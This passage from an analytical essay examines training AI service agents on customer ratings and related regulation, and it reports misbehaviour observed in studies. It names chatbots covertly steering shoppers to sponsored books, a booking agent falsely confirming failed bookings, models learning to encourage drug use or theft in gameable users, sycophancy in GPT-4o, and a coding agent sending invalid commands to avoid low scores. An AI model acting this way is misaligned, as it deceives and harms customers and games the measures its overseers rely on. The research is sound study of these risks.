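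The best evidence on recent models comes from shopping experiments. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of more than 5,000. The experiments ran in January and February 2026 with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. One group used an ordinary search page, and the other four groups used a chatbot.

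| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column is an average accuracy score, and a participant who noticed no bias scores zero. When the chatbot tried to persuade without a label, 22% of its users said they had noticed any steering, and 15% did when it also hid its intent. Those who noticed could usually name the right books. Users of all four chatbot versions were more satisfied with the experience than users of the search page, but no more confident that the book would suit them. A shop that compared the chatbot with the search page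 by satisfaction would choose the chatbot, whether or not it was promoting sponsored books.

The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so a sponsored book was not necessarily a bad one, and the experiment tests whether people notice steering rather than harm. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. After the researchers explained what had happened, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, compared with about one point in the search page group. The choice people made after the explanation is a little like a hindsight rating, except that they had learned about the sales method and had not yet read the book.

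The chatbots rarely lied. They praised the sponsored books, but the methods most closely linked to success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. A company that checked transcripts only for false statements would have missed most of this. An insurance agent could sell agent B's £600 bundle the same way, by sounding unenthusiastic about standalone flood cover.

### Labels and comparison tables

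Salvi and colleagues' warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by less than six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) had already found that people often miss ad labels. In that study, 179 people used a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's models of the time, including GPT-4o, and worked the ads into its answers. About half of the participants noticed no ads even when the chatbot disclosed them.

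Participants found answers with unlabelled ads more credible and helpful than answers with no ads. When the chatbot disclosed the ads, they trusted it less and found it more intrusive. A company that watches its ratings therefore has a reason not to label its ads. If Salvi's result holds more widely, labelling them may lose the company goodwill without much changing what customers buy.

Disclosure worked much better in Erlei's experiments, where customers could see the aim of each seller's AI before choosing which seller to deal with. Customers see a "Sponsored" tag only after the conversation has started, and they have to work out for themselves how much the sponsorship has influenced the advice.

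Customers can also ask for the facts in a different form. In an earlier test, most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative after a gentle nudge from the company running them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) followed up with 12 models and found that a short request for a comparison table defeated the sponsored recommendations in all of them. The table puts the two prices side by side, where they are hard to misread. However, a customer who suspects nothing has no reason to ask for one, and a table of prices would not reveal a missing clause.

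The same paper gives some idea of the commercial interest. Google brought advertising to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. The ChatGPT ads reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. The paper's figures cover only ads shown beside answers, not answers that favour the advertiser.

### What newer models would change

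Participants in these experiments used models ranging from GPT-3 in 2020 to those of late 2025, and only the shopping experiment used the later ones. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so customers will get less bad advice of the kind that Shekar and Bean studied. Developers can also make a model less sycophantic, so the 51% rate on the Reddit posts describes the models that Cheng and colleagues tested and must be measured again for each new one.

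People's reactions probably change more slowly. In two of Cheng's three experiments, participants read fixed texts, and a flattering text from a newer model would presumably please them just as much. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may become more suspicious as they get used to AI salesmanship, but a mistake from a usually reliable agent could be harder to catch.

A better model also doesn't protect customers when its owner instructs it to steer them. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) showed that an assistant running on GPT-4 could steer shoppers towards a product without their knowing. Two years later, Salvi and colleagues found that all five newer models they tested could do the same, with no significant difference between them.

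## What does an agent learn when customer ratings train it?

Meta and OpenAI have gone further than those experiments by training live chatbots on users' reactions. Researchers have also trained smaller models on simulated users, which lets them study harms that no company would knowingly test on customers.

### From a reaction to a reward

Developers first label each answer in the agent's logs by the user's reaction, for example 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 otherwise. They then fit a reward model to estimate p, the probability of a heart, from an answer and the conversation before it. Each logged answer adds −log p to the loss if the user gave a heart and −log(1 − p) if not, and fitting adjusts the model to make the total loss small.

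Developers rarely train an agent on that probability alone. They usually combine it with reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, which they fit to the judgements of paid raters. Training then looks for the agent π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = Σ w_k × E_k[r_k(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this formula, x is a conversation, y is the agent's answer, and π gives the probability of each possible answer. The score from reward model k is r_k, and E_k averages it over a set of conversations when π writes the answers. The weight w_k sets how much that average counts. The starting model is π₀, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over π's answers, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. A larger β penalizes drift more heavily.

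How developers weight the rewards can determine whether an agent tells the truth. Suppose our homeowner's question about floods appears equally often in the conversations for each reward. The honest answer scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for predicted approval. The false answer, "you are covered," scores 0.8 for helpfulness, because raters who haven't read the policy find it nearly as helpful, and 0.9 for predicted approval. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.1 on approval, the honest answer earns a total reward of 0.72 and the false one 0.65. If the developers raise the approval weight to 0.3, the false answer earns more, 0.83 to 0.76.

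The drift penalty determines how much that lead of 0.07 matters. For the agent that maximises J, the odds of the false answer over the honest one are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(0.07/β). If the starting model gives the false answer 1% of the time, the trained agent gives it about 2% of the time when β is 0.1, but 92% of the time when β is 0.01. The penalty keeps the agent about as honest as the starting model only if developers set β high enough, but a high β also limits what the agent can usefully learn.

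### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users can press and hold a message to give it a heart, and about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10%. Given one message with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores had a 0.95 correlation with changes in the live rate of hearts.

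The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In each training step, the model wrote four answers to a prompt, and the researchers trained it on the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, so the rewards conflicted mainly through their effects on the model being trained. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

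| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live rate of hearts, compared with no weight | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to 28 more per 100,000 messages. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but helpfulness scores have no natural zero, so these percentages mean little. If the scores follow the usual formula for such reward models, a gap of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time. That is a modest loss, but a company probably wouldn't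 knowingly accept it for so few extra hearts.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. The model also said goodbye more often, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many closing questions such as "How can I help you further?" A clinic's agent that asked fewer of these questions could miss a serious illness, since people often leave important symptoms out of their first message.

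Two weaknesses of the reward model matter more for service agents. First, it gave low scores to some valid refusals, because users seldom reward a refusal even when it is right. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. Second, the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and they concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone. Such a model might score the true and false answers about flood cover mainly by how warmly the agent phrased them.

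The rate of hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Customers asking a bank about a payment presumably give fewer hearts, so the same training might change a bank's agent less. Han and colleagues suggest a safer design that counts predicted hearts only when the answer scores well for helpfulness. That would probably stop the farewells, but it would stop a false reassurance only if the helpfulness model could detect that it was false.

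### Hearts and retention

Han and colleagues justify using hearts partly by their link to retention, which they define as a user still being active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. When the share of a user's first-day messages that received a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up reactions went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down reactions with 7% lower odds. These results control for several factors, including how many prompts the user sent on the first day. Hearts therefore seem to reflect more than momentary pleasure.

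But people who like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often, so training a model to earn hearts won't necessarily bring anyone back. Even if hearts did cause retention, the strongest version raised the heart rate by only 0.028 percentage points, which at the reported rate would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%. Han and colleagues don't report whether retention changed in the live test, and they warn that long-term signals such as retention can be hard for a reward model to predict.

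Retention also measures the company's success rather than the customer's. A patient whose rash clears up has no reason to return to the clinic's agent, while one who is still ill may return every day. Agent A's customers, who wrongly believe they have flood cover, would probably keep renewing their policies until there was a flood.

### Users who can be gamed

The chatbot in Meta's test became more cheerful with everyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied whether a model could instead learn to treat some users worse than others. It focused on gameable users, whose feedback rewards answers that harm them in the longer run. Other language models simulated all the users.

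The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the researchers trained it towards the conversations that simulated users rated especially high and away from those they rated especially low. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The four settings were booking travel, talking through a personal problem, asking whether to try something harmful, and discussing politics.

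The booking setting is the closest to customer service. The agent's booking tool returned an error that the customer couldn't see, and customers tended to give bad feedback when the agent mentioned it. The trained agent stopped admitting the failure. Sometimes it falsely said the booking had gone through, asked for more details as though nothing had happened, or tried to make the customer reconsider the trip, for instance because of the weather. The false confirmations resemble the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues described.

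In the personal-problem setting, the researchers first made every user gameable, and the model learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft. When they reduced the gameable share to 2%, the model still learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The users' background descriptions indicated which ones were easily persuaded, but the effect also appeared when this wasn't explicit.

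Such a small minority is enough because training rewards the agent for each conversation separately. An agent that can tell users apart gains by misleading the gameable ones and loses nothing by being honest with everyone else. A smaller share gives the training fewer examples, but it doesn't change which behaviour gets the most reward. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit because a model usually knows nothing about them. A bank's agent, however, may have the customer's age, account history and earlier messages.

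This behaviour is also hard to find. If 2% of users were gameable, a reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no gameable user. The model trained with that share of gameable users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A company that relied on those tests would have believed the remedy had worked.

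The other remedy used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The researchers tried four variants, including one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no variant was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the agent from falsely confirming bookings, but the agent then learned to talk customers out of booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. The agent almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user in its written reasoning, so that reasoning was no safeguard either.

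The researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But they concede that some of their simulated feedback is unrealistic. For instance, simulated users who decided to try something harmful always had a good experience and could reward the agent for it. The experiments show that an agent can learn to find gameable users where they exist, but they don't measure how many real customers are gameable.

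### Are larger models safer?

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested whether this depends on the model. The study trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three of the four settings, all but the booking agent. Half of the simulated users were gameable. For each prompt, the model wrote five answers, another model estimated how satisfied the user would be with each, and training favoured the higher-scoring ones.

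A separate AI judge rated how much the model exploited the user in each answer, for instance by encouraging a harmful plan. The judge's ratings agreed with those of three human raters about as well as the humans' ratings agreed with one another. The researchers then measured how much more the model exploited gameable users than other users.

In the personal-problem setting, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. Larger models exploited these users more when the users asked whether to try something harmful (+0.81) or discussed politics (+0.72).

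The instructions seem to explain much of the difference. In the personal-problem setting, the model was instructed to act as a therapist and told that certain users were vulnerable. In the setting where users asked whether to try something harmful, the instructions described only a helpful chatbot, and the model had to infer from a user's phrasing that they wanted approval. Eshuijs and colleagues changed this second setting step by step to resemble the first. After they added the therapist role alone, larger models no longer exploited users more than smaller ones did. Larger models became clearly safer only after the researchers also described the users' vulnerability and removed the differences in phrasing.

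Larger models therefore appear to be better both at following an explicit warning and at detecting that someone wants approval. A company could use this by telling the agent its professional role and which customers need extra care. But most customers who want reassurance don't have a warning on their file, so the settings where larger models did worse may be closer to ordinary customer service.

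The protection came from earlier safety training, not size itself. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest models with it. Testing a model beforehand gave little warning. Three models from the same family showed no exploitation at the start, but by the end the 4-billion-parameter model was worse than the two smaller ones.

Eshuijs and colleagues also examined which features of an answer went with a higher reward. Expressions of caution and plain refusals lowered the reward in all three settings. Referring the user to a professional lowered it in the two advice settings, although a clinic's agent should often do this. Asking the user questions raised the reward in both advice settings, whereas the training on hearts at Meta had reduced closing questions. What an agent learns appears to depend on which reaction the company rewards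 and who gives it.

These results describe a simulated user's preferences, although real patients also gave clinicians lower ratings for refusing requests. The reward judge agreed poorly with a second AI judge, which makes the details less certain. The models are much smaller than today's leading ones, and the researchers leave open whether the pattern continues as models get larger.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

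The best-known case in a deployed product involves GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update to it on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

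The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company says only that the user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse.

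OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that teams inside the company similarly concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But their report suggests that the new reward was not the only cause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version that the company restored.

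Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI released it based on those results and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial also bears on Han and colleagues' argument about retention. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the new version were more likely to come back every day. Both the immediate reactions and the return rate favoured a version that OpenAI withdrew within days, so a company that had used retention instead of ratings would have made the same mistake.

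User feedback did help to correct the error, because ChatGPT's most vocal users began complaining almost immediately. Unlike agent A's customers, they could see the problem, for example when the chatbot said that a café for soggy cereal had potential.

### What the laboratories did next

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI didn't explain the change or say whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were still a reward in training. The company also said it still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

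Commercial pressure continued as well. A company that removes flattery can expect complaints from the people who liked it most. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default that August, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that about 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o every day when OpenAI set its retirement for 13 February 2026, and that some protested.

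Meta became more cautious about using reactions directly, at least for its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind these chatbots in *CharacterFlywheel*. They made the preferences of trained annotators the main reward because users' reactions remained noisy even after heavy filtering. They tried predicting hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation. They kept only thumbs-up and continuation, and used them only to help select example answers for the model to imitate. They say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is still an open research question.

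However, the aim was still engagement. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased it in week-long live trials. The exception, version 12, is a clear case of Goodhart's law. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. Yet real users engaged no more widely than before, and the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had also begun to overuse emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat any rate above 65% as a warning that training has gone too far.

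Their penalty for drift also differed from the one in the formula. It measured drift from a running average of the starting model and later versions, and that average moved during training. Such a penalty slows drift but doesn't keep the agent close to where it began.

Meta could detect version 12's failure because it measured engagement within a week, separately from the reward model. An insurer that cared about uncovered losses could not measure them that soon, so its agent could overfit the ratings for years before the problem appeared in the claims data.

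### Agents that do a job

None of these studies trained an agent for a bank, an insurer or a clinic. In live products, companies have documented flattery, needless farewells and excessive emojis. The agent that lied about bookings and the model that singled out gullible users existed only in simulations. Two other companies have trained agents on real users' behaviour in work closer to customer service.

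Cursor, which makes software for programmers, retrains its coding agent on users' responses as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports small gains in a live trial. The agent's edits survived in users' code 2.3% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%.

The agent also found ways to avoid bad scores. The company had been discarding examples in which the agent sent an invalid command to one of its tools, so the agent learned to send invalid commands when it was likely to fail. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. An insurer's agent might similarly learn to keep asking for documents if the insurer scored only completed claims.

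Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code won't tolerate an agent that only appears to help. This is a fair point about programming, where customers can often see that something is broken. But the company discovered the excessive questions through its own monitoring. The argument is also much weaker for credence goods, whose quality customers can't easily judge even after buying them.

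The closest case to an ordinary company's service agent is a shopping assistant at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, trained it on records of real conversations. In one stage, they looked for messages in which a customer criticised a recommendation, rejected it, compared products or added a requirement. They showed these messages to a copy of the model, which could then judge how the previous answers should have been different. They trained the agent to match the copy's judgement without seeing the messages. This makes good use of the mistakes customers can notice, such as recommending a phone that exceeds their stated budget.

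An earlier stage trained the agent on purchases. The agent ranked ten products and earned a reward of 1 if it placed the one the customer had bought first, 0.63 if second and 0.5 if third. Zhang and colleagues treat the purchase as reliable evidence that the agent met the customer's needs. They report better recommendations and more helpful answers in tests on the company's logs.

A purchase shows more commitment than a heart, but customers buy things they don't need. This reward doesn't depend on whether they keep the product or benefit from it. Under the same rule, an insurer would count every sale of agent B's £600 bundle as a success. The purchase stage also used only conversations that ended in a sale, so it included no examples of an agent correctly advising a customer to buy nothing.

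## Who decides what a good outcome is?

When a company scores its agent by hearts or purchases, success is already defined as the customer liking the answer or buying the product. To score the agent by outcomes, the company has to choose a definition, and reasonable people disagree about the right one. It could rely on the customer's own judgement, on what the customer would think once informed, on measurable things such as money and health, or on whether the advice was sound given what the adviser knew.

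### Four possible standards

The case for the customer's own judgement is that customers know things about their lives that no company does, such as what the money is for, how much a loss would frighten them, and whether they would pay more for a simpler policy. They also live with the result. A company that overrules them claims to know better, often when its own money is at stake, and experts can be wrong too. But customers can judge only what they can see, and agent A's customers couldn't see the flood exclusion.

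We can deal with that problem and still let customers decide by asking what they would think if they knew the facts. Agent A's customers would presumably withdraw their 4.8-star rating if someone showed them the exclusion, and agent C's might raise their 3.9. But someone has to decide which facts to give customers and how to present them. Information may also change fewer minds than expected, since most of Salvi's participants who had kept their book still kept it after learning how a chatbot had steered them.

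Measures of money and health are harder for an agent to inflate than customer satisfaction. An agent can convince a customer that a debt plan is going well, but the customer's belief doesn't change the balance. These measures also detect harm that customers never notice, such as the £400 a year that agent B's customers waste on extras. They often match what customers came for, since someone who asks a bank about debt mostly wants to owe less. But somebody must choose what to measure, and results depend partly on luck.

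Judging the advice by what the adviser knew, as ASIC did with retirement plans, removes the luck.

### A sound investment that loses money

Suppose two savers each have £10,000 to invest for five years. One agent recommends a diversified fund with an 80% chance of growing to £13,000 and a 20% chance of falling to £9,000, which averages £12,200. Another recommends a single speculative share with a 30% chance of reaching £16,000 and a 70% chance of falling to £6,000, which averages £9,000. The fund is better advice for almost anyone. But a company that compared the agents by these two savers' results would have a 30% chance of picking the worse agent, because the speculative share would end up worth more than the fund that often.

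Averaging over more customers helps only if their luck differs. A human adviser's clients tend to buy different investments at different times, but an AI agent might recommend the same fund to 10,000 people in a month. If the fund falls, all 10,000 lose money, so there is still a 20% chance the good advice will look bad.

Grades are reliable only if the standard behind them is sound. The standard must cover what the adviser should have found out, or an agent could excuse a false answer about flood coverage by saying that it never read the policy. Results can still help check the grades. If customers who receive highly graded advice do no better than others over many years and in different markets, something is probably wrong with the grading.

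The four standards can disagree about the same conversation, as these invented cases show.

| Case | Customer's view after the chat | Customer's view given the facts available at the time | Money or health later | Quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's homeowner, in a year without a flood | Good | Bad | Good (saved £150) | Bad |
| Saver in the diversified fund, which falls | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
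| Saver in the speculative share, which rises | Good | Probably bad | Good | Bad |
| Dying patient who declines more treatment after a full explanation | Good | Good | Bad, if measured in months of life | Good |
| Saver who knowingly takes a large tax charge to cash in a pension and care for a parent | Good | Good | Bad | Depends on whether the grader counts the saver's own goals |

The customer's informed view matches the quality of the advice in the first four cases, because both depend on what people could have known at the time. The two can differ in the last case, where the customer understands the cost and wants something other than money.

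### Comfort, respect and the right to choose badly

Outcome-based evaluation can encourage paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. For example, a patient with advanced cancer might have to choose between living for about 12 months, mostly unwell, with another round of treatment and living for about nine months with comfort care at home. An agent scored on survival would have a reason to press for treatment.

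A better health measure only partly solves this. Health economists often multiply each year of life by a weight, where 1 stands for full health and 0 for a state as bad as death. If the months of treatment have a weight of 0.4 and the months at home 0.7, comfort care scores higher, at 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525 against 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 for treatment. If the weight for the months at home is 0.5, comfort care scores 0.375 and treatment scores higher. The weights usually come from surveys of the public, and an average of other people's answers can't determine what this patient should do. The patient may also want to live long enough to meet a grandchild, which the calculation leaves out.

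Judging whether a choice is wise is also different from deciding who has the right to make it. One can think that a customer who spends a pension on a boat is making a mistake and still think the customer has the right to do it. The objection is therefore weaker against measuring outcomes than against training on them. A company that only records what happened to its customers does not interfere with their choices. Training an agent to raise savings balances rewards it for talking the customer out of the boat, perhaps by exaggerating the risks or delaying the withdrawal. A human adviser who discouraged such purchases might influence a few hundred clients, but the agent would influence all of the bank's customers.

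However, the argument from autonomy applies to choices that people make with the relevant facts, and agent A's homeowner never chose to go without flood cover. Respect for the customer's wishes is also a convenient defence for sellers. An ASIC commissioner warned advisers against acting as "order-takers", and those advisers could have said they were only doing what their clients wanted.

Respectful treatment matters whatever the outcome. If an insurer rightly refuses a widow's claim, she receives nothing whether its agent is patient or curt, but the curt agent treats her worse. Her satisfaction rating would be good evidence of how the agent treated her. Agent A likewise wrongs every customer it lies to, including the 99 in 100 who have no flood that year. An outcome score should therefore be used alongside satisfaction ratings and honesty checks.

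It would probably work best for customers to set the goals and for experts to judge how well the advice served those goals. Takayanagi and colleagues did this on a small scale when their financial expert scored stocks against each investor's preferences. Cases where customers have conflicting goals or change their minds would still be hard, but the company would not have to decide, for example, whether comfort is better than a longer life.

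### Britain's four outcomes

Since 31 July 2023, Britain's Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces, has applied to financial products on sale. It names four outcomes: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. Roughly, the product should suit the people it is sold to, the price should be fair for what they get, and they should be able to understand what they are told and get help when they need it.

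None of the four outcomes requires the customer to end up richer, so a sound investment that loses money does not necessarily breach the Duty. Agent A would fail on understanding and agent B on value, even in a year without a flood. The Duty combines several of the standards above, and its support outcome takes some account of how the firm treats people.

The FCA leaves much of the detail to firms, so in practice a firm first decides what a good outcome is, and the regulator can then object. The FCA's review *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) gives one example of good practice in which a firm defined good outcomes separately for each key product and described what customers should experience when they join, use the service and leave. According to the FCA's *Consumer Duty Board Reports* (2024), the board must approve a report on the results at least once a year and confirm whether it is satisfied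 that the firm complies.

This is sensible, because a good outcome from a mortgage is different from a good outcome from travel insurance. But it also lets a firm choose definitions it already meets. The FCA seems aware of that risk, since it praised a firm that reviewed its targets at least once a year and challenged any that were too easy.

For the 2026 review, the FCA surveyed 56 firms and read board reports and other documents firms had sent it. It found that some firms used measures of activity, such as conversion rates and review completion, as proxies for customer outcomes without defining what a good or poor outcome was. A conversion rate, the share of prospective customers who buy, would not distinguish agent B from agent C, since both make a sale. The FCA mostly refers to "some firms" and gives few counts, so we can't tell from its review how common the problem is.

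The FCA appears to treat customers' opinions as useful evidence that is rarely enough alone. One good example in its 2026 review combined feedback and complaints with performance data and tests of outcomes. The same review criticised firms that watched complaints or occasional feedback without linking them to particular risks of harm. The FCA's earlier review, of 180 board reports, called feedback and complaints important metrics that most firms should have. One of its good examples was a bank that assessed price and value using Net Promoter Scores, complaints about charges, and customers' views of its value compared with competitors. All three measures depend on what customers notice, so they could miss agent B's overpricing.

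Its one detailed example of an AI chatbot shows how easily a measure of service can be treated as an outcome. Customers of one firm wanted a quicker way to raise queries, so the firm added a chat to its app. It then used AI to send customers to the right team and to spot words that might indicate vulnerability. Over six months, the average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and the average time to resolve a query from four days to under three hours.

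These are improvements for customers who had been waiting, and the AI directed queries rather than giving financial advice. But neither number measures whether the answers were right, and an agent that quickly told everyone "you are covered" would score just as well. Elsewhere in the same review, the FCA found stronger evidence where firms tested whether a change had reduced repeat contacts, wasted effort by customers and unresolved cases.

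Other FCA examples of good practice dealt more directly with customers' finances. One firm examined its rejected applicants, found that some advertising partners were sending it people without enough income or savings for a high-risk product, and ended two of those partnerships. Another compared customers' deposits with their declared incomes, reviewed the unusual cases individually, and closed the accounts of customers who were borrowing to trade. Those customers presumably wanted to keep trading, so the FCA was endorsing some paternalism, though only for risky products and based on each customer's circumstances.

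The Duty also covers agents that a firm buys from a vendor, because firms remain responsible for services that third parties deliver. The FCA reported that many firms described a customer-focused culture without showing that it affected decisions, and that smaller firms showed little evidence that staff objectives or incentives reflected customer outcomes. An AI agent's closest equivalent to staff incentives is its training signal, which the review does not discuss.

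### American rules judge the recommendation

The United States has no single equivalent of the Consumer Duty, and the standard depends on the seller and the product. Suitability, the older standard for brokers, requires them to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer. Since 2020, brokers who recommend securities to retail customers have had to meet a stricter standard, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) Regulation Best Interest, which covers disclosure, care, conflicts of interest and compliance.

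The SEC wrote that it would assess a recommendation as of the time the broker made it, "and not in hindsight", in a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Regulation Best Interest*. Under that standard, the SEC would not fault a broker for recommending the diversified fund because it later fell, but it could still fault one for recommending the speculative share even if it rose.

"Best interest" is a weaker requirement than it sounds. The law firm Mayer Brown (2019) explains that a broker may recommend a product that costs the customer more, or pays the broker more, as long as the broker satisfies each of the four parts. The duty also arises only when the broker makes a recommendation. The *IABD Staff Bulletin on Duty of Care*, an SEC staff document, notes that investment advisers, however, owe their clients a fiduciary duty throughout the relationship. The difference could matter for an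 agent that answers a customer's questions for years but recommends a security only twice.

Laws against unfair and deceptive practices cover a much wider range of companies but demand less. They broadly forbid a company to mislead customers or cause them substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid, but they don't require it to find the best product for each customer. Agent A's false statement would be an obvious target, but agent B might sell its overpriced bundle legally if it described the contents and price accurately. State attorneys general are already using consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws against AI products instead of waiting for new laws, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026).

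These rules still apply when a regulated firm uses an AI agent. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, states in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that its rules are meant to be technologically neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. SEC chairman Paul Atkins took the same view, saying that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium," in remarks reported in JD Supra's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI*.

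FINRA also raises a concern close to the one about customer ratings, warning that an agent with a poorly designed reward function could optimise its decisions in ways that hurt investors. But it doesn't mention satisfaction scores, and it only lists measures that firms "may wish to consider", such as human oversight, records of what the agent does and limits on its actions. A broker could follow every suggestion and still train its agent on customers' thumbs-up reactions.

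The law is less settled when the company behind the agent is not a registered broker or adviser. In June 2026, two members of Congress asked the SEC when an agent or its developer would have to register, and whether agents that help people trade would have to act in the user's best interest and disclose conflicts (Foster and Sherman, 2026, *Request for Information re Agentic Trading*). The SEC's director of investment management had raised similar questions about AI models, including whether a model would need to register as an adviser and how the agency would supervise it, according to Mondaq's *SEC director encourages AI innovation and industry dialogue*.

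*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite. The law still applies to a bank's agent, but the bank has less direction on how to comply. Regulators are also examining whether banks' policies on liability for AI agents are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

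| Rule | Whom it binds | What it judges | Position of AI agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
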